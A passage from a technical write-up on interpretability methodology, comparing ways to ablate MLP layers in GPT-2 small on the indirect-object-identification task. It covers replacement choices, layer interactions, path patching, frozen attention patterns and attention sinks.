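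$$\text{gap}(A) = \mathbb{E}_A\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}(M_A(x), M(x)) = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge g(a^*)$$

The inequality holds because $a^*$ minimises $g$, and an average of values that are all at least $g(a^*)$ cannot be smaller than $g(a^*)$. $\blacksquare$

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its first step fails when the replacement depends on $x$. It does extend to several layers if we treat the outputs of all twelve MLP layers as one long vector. The same argument then shows that the best set of twelve constants does at least as well as any other input-independent set. The experimenter has to train the twelve constants together, because the best constant for one layer depends on what the others contribute.

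Li and Janson trained constants jointly in this way for the opposite experiment, in which they replaced the later attention layers' outputs at the last token and left the MLP layers running. In GPT-2 XL, the loss fell below 0.01 when they replaced only the attention layers after about layer 35, so by then the last position already held nearly all the information from earlier tokens needed for the prediction.

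The proof implies that if a replacement produces a larger gap than the optimal constant does, the excess is spoofing, because the optimal constant reveals no more about the prompt than that replacement does. The optimal gap can also include some spoofing. If a component always sends a strong and precise signal, there may be no value that later layers treat as neutral.

### What the choice changed on IOI

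Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time, and measured the gap for each on the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, for the median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
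| Rank correlation with the counterfactual gap | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the damage under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation. Zero ablation also matches counterfactual ablation least closely on which components matter most.

In the two rows for counterfactual ablation, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap for the median component, but on average the counterfactual gap is more than eight times the optimal gap. Nearly all of the difference must therefore come from the half of the components where the two methods differ most. Almost any reasonable replacement works for components that hardly matter, but the methods give different results for the important components, which are the ones an experimenter wants to measure.

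These figures pool heads with MLP layers, and heads outnumber MLP layers twelve to one, so the medians mostly describe heads. But a KL divergence is never negative, so if 156 gaps average 0.0035 nats, no single gap, including MLP0's, can exceed $156 \times 0.0035$, or about 0.55 nats. A gap that large could still make the wrong name more likely than the right one.

The differences persist when the experimenter ablates most of the model. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits that kept 1,000 of the model's more than 32,000 connections. When they replaced everything else with optimal constants, the gap was 32% smaller than the best they found with counterfactual values, 62% smaller than with means and 88% smaller than with resampling.

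The choice of replacement also affected how Li and Janson judged the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. When they used means, resampling or counterfactual values, automatic searches found smaller circuits with gaps 84% to 85% lower than that circuit's. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size improved on the hand-made one by only 29%. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing had made a good circuit look poor. But trained constants might also make up for what a poor circuit leaves out. Li and Janson acknowledge a related risk, that the constants may bring out mechanisms the model does not normally use. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms. However, IOI is not very complex, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has backup name movers for it, which take over when the usual name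 movers are off.

### Which prompts to average over

Mean ablation keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common, so those prompts determine what the test removes. Wang and colleagues first tried zeros and got noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a layer's average output as an implicit bias. They switched to means over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the IOI sentences would keep the information that a name repeats, which the task depends on.

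An average over the task's own prompts can retain even more than that. Suppose every sentence in the test set begins "When Mary and John", or the same words with other names, and the second name is always the one that repeats. If an MLP layer passes on the duplicate-token heads' signal, its average output would encode that the repeated name is the fourth word. With that average inserted into every run, the name movers would attend to the right name every time. The heads would pass the test even though the inserted constant had supplied the position. Averaging over both name orders in equal numbers removes this leak, and averaging over sentences without a repeated name removes the signal altogether.

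Optimal constants can leak information about the task in the same way. The experimenter trains them on the task's own prompts, so they may encode anything that is true of all those prompts. Being independent of $x$ only prevents them from encoding differences between test prompts. If detecting that a name repeats is part of what the heads are supposed to do on their own, passing the test with optimal constants is weaker evidence than passing it with averages over three-name sentences.

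Wang and colleagues computed a separate mean for each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another. A mean across templates would mix the two and destroy grammatical information unrelated to choosing between the names. But a mean within a template varies with the template, so it carries some information about the current prompt. Strictly, this is partial ablation, and the guarantee for the optimal constant applies only within one template at a time.

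Li and Janson instead averaged over 20,000 IOI prompts at each position, regardless of template. This created another leak because the prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the "average" there is that prompt's own output. They solved this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Any average over too few examples has the same problem, since each example makes up a large part of its own replacement.

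Positions in ordinary text can't be aligned by grammatical role, so experimenters usually pool them, using one vector per layer for the whole sequence. For their circuit experiments, Li and Janson trained one constant per component for all positions, starting from an average that excluded the first ten positions, where the position embeddings may behave unusually. Very large activations at the first token can also distort a pooled mean. The trained constants still gave much smaller gaps than the other methods did with a separate value for each position, so pooling may lose little when the constants are optimal. This doesn't show that a pooled mean is just as safe, because it isn't trained and so has no way to correct a bad starting point.

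Resampling requires a corresponding choice of how similar the other prompt should be. Li and Janson also tested a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All those prompts follow one template, so two random prompts differ only in the noun and the year, and resampling did relatively little damage. It did much more damage on IOI, which has many templates, so two random prompts can differ at nearly every position.

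### Are values from real runs safer than constants?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual values for all the evaluations in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Following earlier studies, they argue that this practice sets components only to values that those components actually take on some input. In the second toy case, for example, a constant of 0 never occurs, and either of the values that do occur would have left the prediction unchanged.

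Li and Janson reply that a realistic value for one component does not make the whole state realistic. Components are so interdependent that one can often predict a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Replacing one component's value with its value from another prompt therefore nearly always creates a combination that the intact model would never produce. Li and Janson also use a two-label classifier to show that a perfectly realistic value can still do the most harm, because it identifies the wrong input.

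I find neither argument decisive for MLP layers in general, because the answer depends on how later layers use the outputs. Counterfactual values have an advantage when $x$ and $\pi(x)$ share all but a few tokens, since few outputs then conflict. The advantage disappears when the natural partner has an extra word, as in Li and Janson's example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". After "not", every replacement output comes from one word earlier in the sentence, so the vector for "a" appears where the vector for "city" should be.

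Mueller and colleagues add that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the partner sentence replaces a name with a random one, the model only has to choose the right name over a random name, which is easier than producing the right name unaided. They therefore fix one partner for each prompt, so that they test all methods on the same task.

### When zeros are harsh and when they are lenient

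On IOI, zeros gave the largest average gap of the six methods, but that does not make zero ablation the strictest test when the experiment is keep-only. A keep-only result that survives zero ablation is therefore not necessarily safe.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and studied its 46,080 individual MLP neurons and attention-head channels. When he replaced the components that contributed most to a prediction with zeros, means or resampled values, the share of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points between the three methods. His explanation is that all three remove the component's large contribution.

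He reports that the choice matters "a great deal" for the keep-only test. In this test, he kept a small set of components at the position of the prediction, set every other component there to zero, and checked whether the model still produced the same token. A search found sets that preserved the token for 115 predictions, with a median size of eight. Keeping eight random components never preserved the token, and keeping the eight largest contributors preserved it for only 7% of predictions.

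But before the search he had to set aside 12% of the sample, because the model produced the right token with nothing kept. In those cases the token embedding was enough once everything that normally counteracts it was removed. That counteracting effect is large in the intact model, where the contributions against the predicted token add up to about twenty times the net contribution in its favour.

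An invented example shows how this can reverse the order of the methods. Suppose the kept components put the right answer 3 logits ahead of "the", while the average output of all the others favours "the" by 5 because it is a common word. Replacing the other outputs with zeros leaves the right answer 3 logits ahead, while replacing them with their means puts it 2 behind. In a removal test, nearly the whole model is still running and may depend on the average of the missing part, so zeros can do extra damage. In a keep-only test, the missing part includes most of what favours other tokens, so zeros can make the test too easy to pass.

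Switching off all the MLP layers and keeping all the heads is a keep-only test. It is unusual because it keeps more than nine tenths of the components, counting each head and each MLP layer as one. Zeroing the MLP layers may remove an offset that the heads depend on, and it may also remove whatever the MLP layers contribute to predicting common words such as "the". Either effect could dominate, and we can't tell which from a single run with zeros.

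One remedy is to measure the score with everything ablated and subtract it. Mueller and colleagues build this into their measure of how well a circuit accounts for the model:

$$f = \frac{s(\text{circuit}) - s(\text{everything ablated})}{s(\text{intact}) - s(\text{everything ablated})}$$

where $s$ is the score, in their case a logit difference. Suppose the intact model scores 4, the heads alone score 3, and the model with heads and MLP layers both ablated scores 1. The heads then account for two thirds of the behaviour, not three quarters.

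Oskin also repeated a version of his search with a more natural background than zeros. He replaced each layer's missing output with a fixed linear function of the state that the layer received, which captures about three quarters of what a layer adds. The median set contained 18 components with this background and 16 with zeros, and he concludes that small sets suffice either way. However, the linear background is not neutral, because it depends on the current state and so passes on information about the prompt. By itself, it produced the right token for a quarter of the predictions. These experiments also don't support the claim that heads are enough, because two thirds to three quarters of the components in the small sets were MLP neurons, and the rest of the sequence ran normally, including its MLP layers.

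Some conclusions hold when the replacement changes. Li and Subramani compared a task's own circuit with other tasks' circuits using zeros as the replacement, then repeated the comparison with means and reached the same conclusions. Both sides of the comparison use the same replacement, so much of the spoofing probably cancels. This cancellation doesn't occur in an experiment with an absolute pass mark, such as 80% of the intact model's logit difference, or in a search for circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work to warn that a different replacement may lead to a different circuit for the same model and task.

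### What speaks for each choice

Only zero ablation tests claims about the model with its MLPs removed, and it needs no reference prompts. Its weakness is that ordinary training never teaches a model to treat an MLP output of zero as "no information". Li and Janson note that training with dropout, which switches off random components, would teach this. But dropout would also encourage the model to spread each computation over many components, so the experimenter would be studying a different model.

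The counterfactual mean is the natural first choice for testing the claim that the MLPs act as constants. It preserves fixed offsets, removes information about the names and the fact that one repeats, and requires only one pass over the reference prompts, with no training. The plain mean over the task's own prompts takes just as little compute but may retain some information about the answer.

Resampling is worth running when the later layers may respond to the size of an MLP output, as in the second toy case, because the average of vectors that point in different directions tends to be shorter than the vectors themselves. Resampling adds noise, so the experimenter should average the results over several random prompts for each test prompt. Counterfactual ablation suits a narrow question, such as whether the heads can distinguish the two names, if every prompt has a partner that lines up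 with it token for token.

A failure is most convincing under optimal ablation. If the heads fail even when the best constants replace all the MLP outputs, they would do no better with zeros, means or resampled values, measured by the same loss on the same prompts. Gradient descent may miss the best constants, so running it from several starting points helps. A pass is less convincing because the experimenter has added trained parameters to the model. Using one 768-entry vector for each of GPT-2 small's twelve MLP layers adds 9,216 parameters, and using a separate vector for each position adds many times more. The test should therefore use names and sentences that were not used to train the constants.

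In the IOI experiment, I would first replace the MLP outputs with their averages over three-name sentences, and train constants to use instead only if the heads fail to predict the right name. If the heads succeed with the trained constants, the averages probably caused the failure, unless the constants encode the position of the right name.

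## Running the ablations: single layers, groups of layers and separate paths

Once the experimenter has chosen replacement values, each ablation is a forward pass through the same model on the same prompts, with some MLP outputs swapped. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse interventions, then trying finer ones, and leaving path patching for last. For GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, the runs could go in this order:

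```
score(layers, positions):
    for each test prompt:
        run the model, but for every listed layer and position
            add c[layer, position] to the residual stream
            in place of the MLP output
        store the logit difference and the loss on the right name

baseline = score(none, none)
c = replacement vectors, from intact runs on the reference prompts

for k in 0..11:   score({k}, all)          # each MLP alone
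score({0..11}, all)                        # all MLPs
score({1..11}, all)                        # all except MLP0
for k in 2..10:   score({k..11}, all)      # groups growing from the end
for k in 1..10:   score({0..k}, all)       # groups growing from the start
for p in (first name, second name, repeated name, last word):
    score({0..11}, {p})                    # one position at a time
```

The replacements should come from the intact model even when a run ablates several layers. If the constant for layer 5 depended on which earlier layers were ablated, the runs would not be comparable.

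Two checks on the code are worth doing first. Replacing every MLP output with its original value on the same prompt must reproduce the baseline exactly. Ablating MLP11 everywhere except at the last word must leave the prediction unchanged, because no later attention layer can carry its output to that position.

This program requires 34 runs over the prompts, not counting those at single positions. Testing every possible group of layers would require $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ runs.

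### The IOI knockouts

Wang and colleagues ran the single-layer knockouts and one joint knockout on IOI, all by mean ablation.

| Knocked out | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.56 |
| MLP0 | negative, close to the value in the last row |
| Any one of MLP1 to MLP11 | little changed |
| MLP1 to MLP11 together | −1.1 |

They show the single-layer effects in a chart but give no numbers in the text, writing that the layers after the first don't seem to play a big role individually. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found the same pattern in GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it on IOI, after fine-tuning it on corrupted versions of the task, and after reversing the corruption. Only MLP0 mattered much, and the paper treats that layer as an extension of the token embedding. Ablating one layer at a time doesn't show what the later layers do together.

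After the joint knockout the model fails at the task, but its prediction still depends on which name repeats. The logit difference averages −1.1, so the model now favours the repeated name. A model that could not tell the names apart would average near zero, because both names come from the same list and the sentences use both orders. Two of the heads that detect repeated names, 0.1 and 0.10, are in the first attention layer and read the residual stream before any MLP layer has written to it, so they work normally in every MLP ablation. Perhaps the heads that copy names still do so but no longer avoid John, who appears twice.

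### Why single-layer results do not predict the joint result

Let $D(S)$ be the fall in the mean logit difference after knocking out a set of layers $S$. We can always write it as a sum of single effects and interactions:

$$D(S) = \sum_{k \in S} D(\{k\}) + \sum_{\{k,l\} \subseteq S} I_{kl} + \dots$$

$$I_{kl} = D(\{k,l\}) - D(\{k\}) - D(\{l\})$$

The dots stand for terms that involve three or more layers. For the eleven layers after MLP0, the expansion has 2,047 terms, and the single-layer knockouts determine only 11 of them. Those 11 predict the joint effect only if the other 2,036 sum to zero. *ObserverBench* (2026) tests whether adding the pairwise terms improves the prediction for groups of attention heads on IOI. Measuring the pairwise terms for the eleven MLP layers would take 55 more runs.

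In Wang and colleagues' experiment, knocking out the eleven MLP layers together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to -1.1, a fall of 4.66. If the layers did not interact, the single knockouts would lower it by an average of 0.42 each, or 12% of the intact logit difference. An effect of that size might still count as "not a big role", so that description does not rule out that eleven modest effects simply add up. Reporting the sum of the single effects beside the joint effect would show whether they do.

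Interactions can make the two numbers very different. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, describe a case in which several correlated signals feed into a function that saturates, so that most of the signals are enough to produce nearly the full output. The softmax in an attention head is such a function. Suppose a name mover chooses between Mary and John, and Mary's attention score is 8 higher. Each of eleven MLP layers contributes 1 to this lead, and the rest of the model contributes −3. The weight on Mary is then

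| MLP layers knocked out | Lead in attention score | Weight on "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.9997 |
| Any one | 7 | 0.9991 |
| All eleven | −3 | 0.047 |

The effects of the eleven single-layer ablations add up to less than 0.01, while ablating all eleven layers together has an effect of 0.95. A researcher who ran only the single-layer ablations would conclude that the MLP layers have no influence on where this head attends.

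### Growing groups and selected positions

Ablating MLP layers from the last one backwards, adding one layer at a time, helps to locate a failure. Ablating MLP layers $k$ to 11 leaves the input to every head in blocks 0 to $k$ unchanged, because each block's attention layer runs before its MLP layer. This makes it convenient to test the IOI circuit in stages.

| MLP layers ablated | Circuit heads that still receive normal input |
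|---|---|
| 11 | all |
| 9 to 11 | all up to the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, but not 10.0 |
| 7 to 11 | duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, and the S-inhibition heads in block 7 |
| 5 to 11 | duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and the induction heads in block 5 |
| 1 to 11 | duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 only |

If the logit difference survives the second row but collapses in the third, either MLP7 or MLP8 is needed once the later layers are off, possibly because it provides input to the S-inhibition heads in block 8 or to the name movers. The same layer may look unimportant when all the later layers are running. For the same reason, growing the group from the first layer gives a different sequence of results. If the damage appears when different layers are added in the two sequences, the layers interact. However, every group grown from the first layer includes MLP0,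 and ablating MLP0 alone already makes GPT-2 small fail at IOI.

Ablating MLP layers at selected positions separates two roles they might have, preparing the names and reading out the answer. A later token cannot affect an earlier one in these models, so an MLP output at the last word can change only the computation there, such as a name mover's query or the final logits. An MLP output at "Mary" can affect the prediction only if some head attends to that position, or to a later position that has already received the information. If ablating MLP layers at the names makes the heads fail, but ablating them only at the last word does not, the heads need MLP layers to prepare the names but not to read out the answer.

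In the original study, Wang and colleagues treat a head at one position as a separate component, and their circuit keeps only 1.1% of these components. Ablating an MLP layer at every position is therefore a much broader intervention than knocking out one node of that circuit. Positions can interact just as layers can, so the runs should ablate them jointly as well as separately. Because the 15 templates place the names at different positions, the experimenter has to select positions by role, such as "the repeated name", rather than by number.

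### Ablating attention as well

Even a complete set of MLP ablations cannot determine how much of a prediction is due to attention. For that, the experimenter needs to ablate the attention layers too, both with and without the MLP layers running. Suppose the four runs give these average losses in nats:

| | MLP layers running | MLP layers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention running | 3 | 7 |
| Attention ablated | 8 | 10 |

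With the MLP layers ablated, turning attention on lowers the loss by 3 nats, from 10 to 7. With the MLP layers running, it lowers the loss by 5, from 8 to 3. Likewise, turning the MLP layers on lowers the loss by 2 nats without attention and by 4 with it. Together, the two kinds of layer lower the loss by 7 nats. Attention can provide 3 of these alone, the MLP layers can provide 2 alone, and the other 2 require both.

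Attention's share of the 7 nats is therefore 43% if we add it first and 71% if we add it second. The average over the two orders, 57%, is called the Shapley value, after a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It is a reasonable convention, but it splits the shared 2 nats equally by definition. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, neither the head nor the neuron raises "Prize" without the other, so the whole benefit is shared and a percentage for either part would be meaningless.

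The interaction also depends on the metric. Suppose two components each add 3 to the right answer's logit lead over a single rival, and the lead is −3 with both ablated. Their effects on the logit difference add exactly. But the cross-entropy, $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{lead}})$, falls from 3.05 with neither component to 0.69 with one and 0.05 with both. Whichever component we restore first lowers the loss by 2.36 nats, and the other lowers it by only 0.64. So an interaction in the loss may come from the shape of the loss function, and the experimenter should check whether it also appears in the logit difference.

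Sometimes effects in a real model do add up. Wang and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads pass on two signals about the repeated name, one for its position and one for its identity. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences, in which the position signal was either right or inverted and the identity signal was right, random or inverted. Across the six combinations, the mean logit difference ranged from 3.55 with both signals right to −3.16 with both inverted. They fitted the results with

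$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 or −1 for the position signal and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the identity signal. The average error was 7% of the intact logit difference. Here it does make sense to call the position signal more than twice as important as the identity signal, because its effect is nearly the same whatever the other signal is. The same four-run experiment on attention and MLP layers would show whether we can compare them so simply.

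### Direct and total effects

A knockout measures a layer's total effect on the output through every route. For example, MLP9 can raise the logit of "Mary" by adding to the residual stream at the last word, by changing the query of head 10.0, or by changing what MLP10 receives. We have to separate these routes to learn whether an MLP layer writes the answer itself or prepares something for the heads.

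Path patching does this by changing a component's output for only some of the later components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the method as four forward passes. The version below, like Wang and colleagues', lets the outputs of later MLP layers change in response. It measures the effect of an MLP layer $m$ on a receiver $r$, which can be the final state of the residual stream or a later head's query, key or value input.

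1. Run the partner prompt and save the output of $m$.
2. Run the test prompt and save the output of every attention head.
3. Run the test prompt again with $m$'s output from the partner prompt. Hold every attention head at its saved output, but recompute the later MLP layers and the normalization. Save what $r$ would receive.
4. Run the test prompt once more, changing only $r$ to the value saved in step 3, and let everything after $r$ respond normally.

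The effect is the change in logit difference between the intact run and the last run. Holding the heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route that passes through another head on the way to $r$. When $r$ is the final state of the residual stream, step 4 consists only of the last normalization and the unembedding. Wang and colleagues averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Besides running the single-layer knockouts, they used this method to measure each MLP layer's direct effect on the logits. They call the effect of a knockout the indirect effect, but a knockout also changes the layer's direct path to the logits, so "total effect" is more accurate.

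A narrower definition of direct effect excludes paths through later MLP layers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures an MLP layer's direct effect by subtracting the layer's output from the residual stream just before the final normalization and adding its output from the other prompt. This leaves the outputs of all later layers unchanged. If MLP9 affects the answer only through MLP10, the effect is direct under Wang and colleagues' definition and indirect under this one. MLP11 has no later layers, so its direct and total effects must be equal under both definitions, which provides another check on the code.

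The same paper calculates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, so the result also includes any interaction between the routes. Changing every indirect route while leaving the direct one alone may therefore give a different number, just as attention's contribution was either 3 or 5 nats in the example above.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to hypotheses about any set of paths. They illustrate the method with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, on a residual stream:

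$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

They give each occurrence of the input its own copy, so that each path through the network has a separate input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Let $f_0$ be an MLP layer and $f_1$ the attention layer after it. Putting the partner prompt in $x_3$ and the test prompt everywhere else tests whether the attention layer depends on what the MLP layer computed from the test prompt. Putting the partner prompt only in $x_1$ tests the MLP layer's direct contribution to the output. Putting it in both $x_1$ and $x_3$ is ordinary counterfactual ablation of the MLP layer. Each further layer doubles the number of paths, and GPT-2 small's 24 layers would give almost 17 million even without separating the heads. In practice, experimenters therefore separate only the paths that have different roles under the hypothesis.

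Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to the standard account of induction heads, in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. When they kept only the paths in that account, they could explain 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss, where 0% corresponds to assuming that the heads don't matter. The figure rose to 73.5% after they added other paths, including ones for longer matches and for copying without an exact match.

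All the missing paths in that result ran through attention, because the model had no MLP layers. So if a researcher ablates the MLP layers, keeps only a few named heads and gets a poor prediction, the removed heads may be responsible. The test should keep all the heads running before attributing a poor prediction to the loss of the MLP layers.

### Frozen attention patterns

An MLP layer can change where a later attention head attends, through the head's queries and keys, or what the head writes, through its values. Olsson and colleagues separated these two effects when ablating attention heads, using a method they call pattern-preserving ablation, which also works for MLP layers. The experimenter runs the intact model on a prompt and records every attention pattern, then runs the same prompt with the MLP layers ablated and forces each head to use its recorded pattern. The ablation then changes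 the value vectors but not the attention patterns.

The opposite run is also possible. The experimenter records the patterns while the MLP layers are off, then forces them on a model whose MLP layers are on. This gives four combinations:

| Attention patterns | MLP layers | What the run leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| From the intact run | running | nothing |
| From the intact run | ablated | the MLP layers' effect on what the model writes |
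| From the ablated run | running | the MLP layers' effect on where heads attend |
| From the ablated run | ablated | both |

"What the model writes" includes the heads' outputs and the MLP layers' direct contributions to the logits. The last row is the same as the ordinary ablation, so it needs no extra run. As with attention and MLP layers, the two effects may not add up to the total.

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) ablated one attention head at a time in small language models to study how well the models predict human reading times. They found that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results. This is weak evidence that the two methods would also give similar results for MLP layers, because later heads compute their queries and keys from the whole residual stream, and removing twelve MLP layers usually changes much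 more of it than removing one head.

The larger problem is that intact MLP layers helped produce the frozen patterns. In the intact model, the three name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. When Wang and colleagues disrupted the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries, more of their attention went to the first mention of the repeated name. The choice between Mary and John is therefore mostly made in the attention pattern. If the ablated model is given that pattern, it only has to copy from the position that already gets most of the attention.

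A control for whether the recorded patterns determine the answer is to record them on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", then use them on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with the MLP layers ablated. The correct completion of the second sentence is "John". If the model predicts "Mary", the recorded patterns have determined the answer, and the frozen-pattern test shows only that the heads can copy.

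Experimenters can also write the attention patterns by hand. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes doing this in two-layer attention-only models. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. For an induction head, attending to the first token of the sequence and to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token recovered about 65%. Also matching on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. In a model with MLP layers, a hand-written pattern would still help the heads, but the experimenter would know exactly what help it gave, whereas a recorded pattern can reflect anything the MLP layers computed.

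### The minimum set of runs

Anyone who claims that attention heads account for a prediction should report at least these runs, all on the same prompts:

- the intact model;
- the model with all MLP layers ablated and the attention patterns recomputed;
- the model with all MLP layers except MLP0 ablated;
- the model with each MLP layer ablated alone, with the sum of the effects printed beside the joint effect;
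- the model with attention ablated, and with both attention and MLP layers ablated;
- the model with all MLP layers ablated and frozen attention patterns, labelled as the weaker test.

For GPT-2 small, this takes 18 forward passes per prompt, and the control task doubles the work. The results for each run should include the logit difference, the cross-entropy and the spread of both across prompts. Path patching is necessary only for testing claims about a specific path, such as the claim that the MLP layers matter only because they help the name mover heads attend to the right name.

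## When removing MLPs breaks the model for reasons unrelated to the task

GPT-2 small fails at indirect object identification (IOI) when a researcher ablates MLP0 alone. This could be because MLP0 helps the model choose between names such as Mary and John, or because the later heads can no longer recognise any word. MLP ablation can cause this more general damage in several ways. The heads may no longer receive tokens in the form they learned to read, they may lose the attention sink at the first token, or the later layers may receive inputs unlike any in training. There are controls for each problem, but each control restores something the ablation was meant to remove.

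### MLP0 as an extension of the embedding

In GPT-2, every head from block 1 onwards reads a residual stream that already contains MLP0's output, and training fitted the heads' matrices to that stream. If an experimenter sets MLP0's output to zero, the stream still contains the embedding of "Mary", so no information about the name is lost. But if the later heads read "Mary" from the directions where MLP0 normally writes it, they will fail to copy the name even though it is available in another form.

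McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence in *Copy Suppression* that GPT-2 small works this way. They ran the model normally up to and including MLP0, then subtracted the raw token embedding from the residual stream, so later layers received information about the token only through the first block's output. The average loss on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 web documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the rest of the model evidently doesn't need the raw embedding. However, GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a raw embedding left in the stream tends to raise the logit of the current token. Removing it may therefore have a benefit that hides a small harm.

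McDougall and colleagues define a token's effective embedding as MLP0's output for that token when the first attention layer is ablated. They used it to study head 10.7, which lowers the logit of a word if earlier layers are predicting it and it has already appeared in the text. They passed each token's effective embedding through the head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also used unembedding vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys, and the matching token received the head's highest score 95.7% of the time. So the head can identify a token from MLP0's output through both its keys and its values.

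The effective embedding explains only part of head 10.7's attention, though. In the cases where the head helped most, the words it attended to most received an average attention weight of 0.21. When the researchers kept only the part of each key input parallel to the effective embedding, the weight fell by a median of 0.09. It fell by only 0.06 when they instead used the state the model builds for a word if every head can attend only to that word and the first token. Blocks 1 to 9 therefore seem to continue processing single tokens after MLP0.

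If the model collapses because it has lost MLP0's preprocessing, ablating MLP0 alone should do about as much damage as ablating all the MLP layers. The damage should come from ablating it at the positions of words that the heads have to recognise or copy, and it should affect any task that depends on which words are in the prompt. To control for this, researchers usually leave MLP0 running and ablate the rest. If the model still performs the task, the result supports a claim about attention heads plus one MLP layer rather than attention alone.

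If MLP0 is left running, it may do part of the task, depending on what information it receives. In GPT-2, it runs after the first attention layer, which contains the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10. It could therefore combine "this word is John" with "this word has occurred before", which is part of the task. A stricter control replaces MLP0's output with the effective embedding, a fixed vector looked up for each token, so MLP0 cannot combine information from different positions. With the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, each token still adds its own separate term to the logits, as it did when the MLP outputs were constants, but that term is now computed from a better embedding. In Pythia models, attention and MLP layers in the same block receive the same input, so MLP0 receives only the token embedding and the lookup table reproduces its output exactly.

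A table built from GPT-2's token embeddings leaves out what MLP0 does with the position embeddings. This matters most at the first position.

### How MLP layers create an attention sink

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token contains information useful to the head. In many models, such a head puts most of its weight on the first token, whose value vector adds little or adds nearly the same thing at every position.

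Consider a head reading "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which has 14 tokens counting the comma. Suppose the first token gets an attention score of 4 and every other token gets 0. The weight on the first token is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 13} = 0.81$$

and the other 13 tokens share 0.19. If an ablation lowers the first token's score to 0, all the weights become 1/14 and the other tokens share 0.93. The head now adds almost five times as much of their content to the stream. John appears twice and Mary once, so if the head copies words, it pushes towards the wrong name. No MLP layer had to contribute anything about the names for this to happen.

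In many models the sink depends on massive activations (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*), which are single entries of the residual stream that exceed 100 and are at least roughly 1,000 times the median entry. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 entries qualified on a short sentence. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The large values were at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They hardly depended on the text, and over 100 sequences the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. From the layer after they appeared, attention concentrated on the tokens that carried them.

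*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an MLP layer causes attention heads to concentrate on the first token. In LLaMA3 8B, the researchers set MLP0's output to zero at the first token only. They then measured the sink rate, the share of heads in a layer that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.3. The rate was between 0.85 and 1 in the intact model and 0 at every depth after the ablation. The length of the first token's vector also stayed within twice that of the other tokens. Removing one vector at one position therefore changed where most of the model's heads attend, although they may not have ignored the first token entirely, since a head giving it a weight of 0.29 would not count towards the sink rate.

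Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the large values in several stages, so ablating one layer at a time can underestimate how much those values matter. In models where a single layer produces them, the position of that layer varies. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) locates it at MLP1 in Llama 2 7B, MLP3 in Llama 2 13B and MLP6 in Qwen3 8B, counting from zero. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the values in Qwen3-4B to one MLP layer well after the first, and reports that sinks begin in the layer after it. In these models, keeping only MLP0 may restore the token preprocessing but still destroy the sink.

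### The sink in GPT-2

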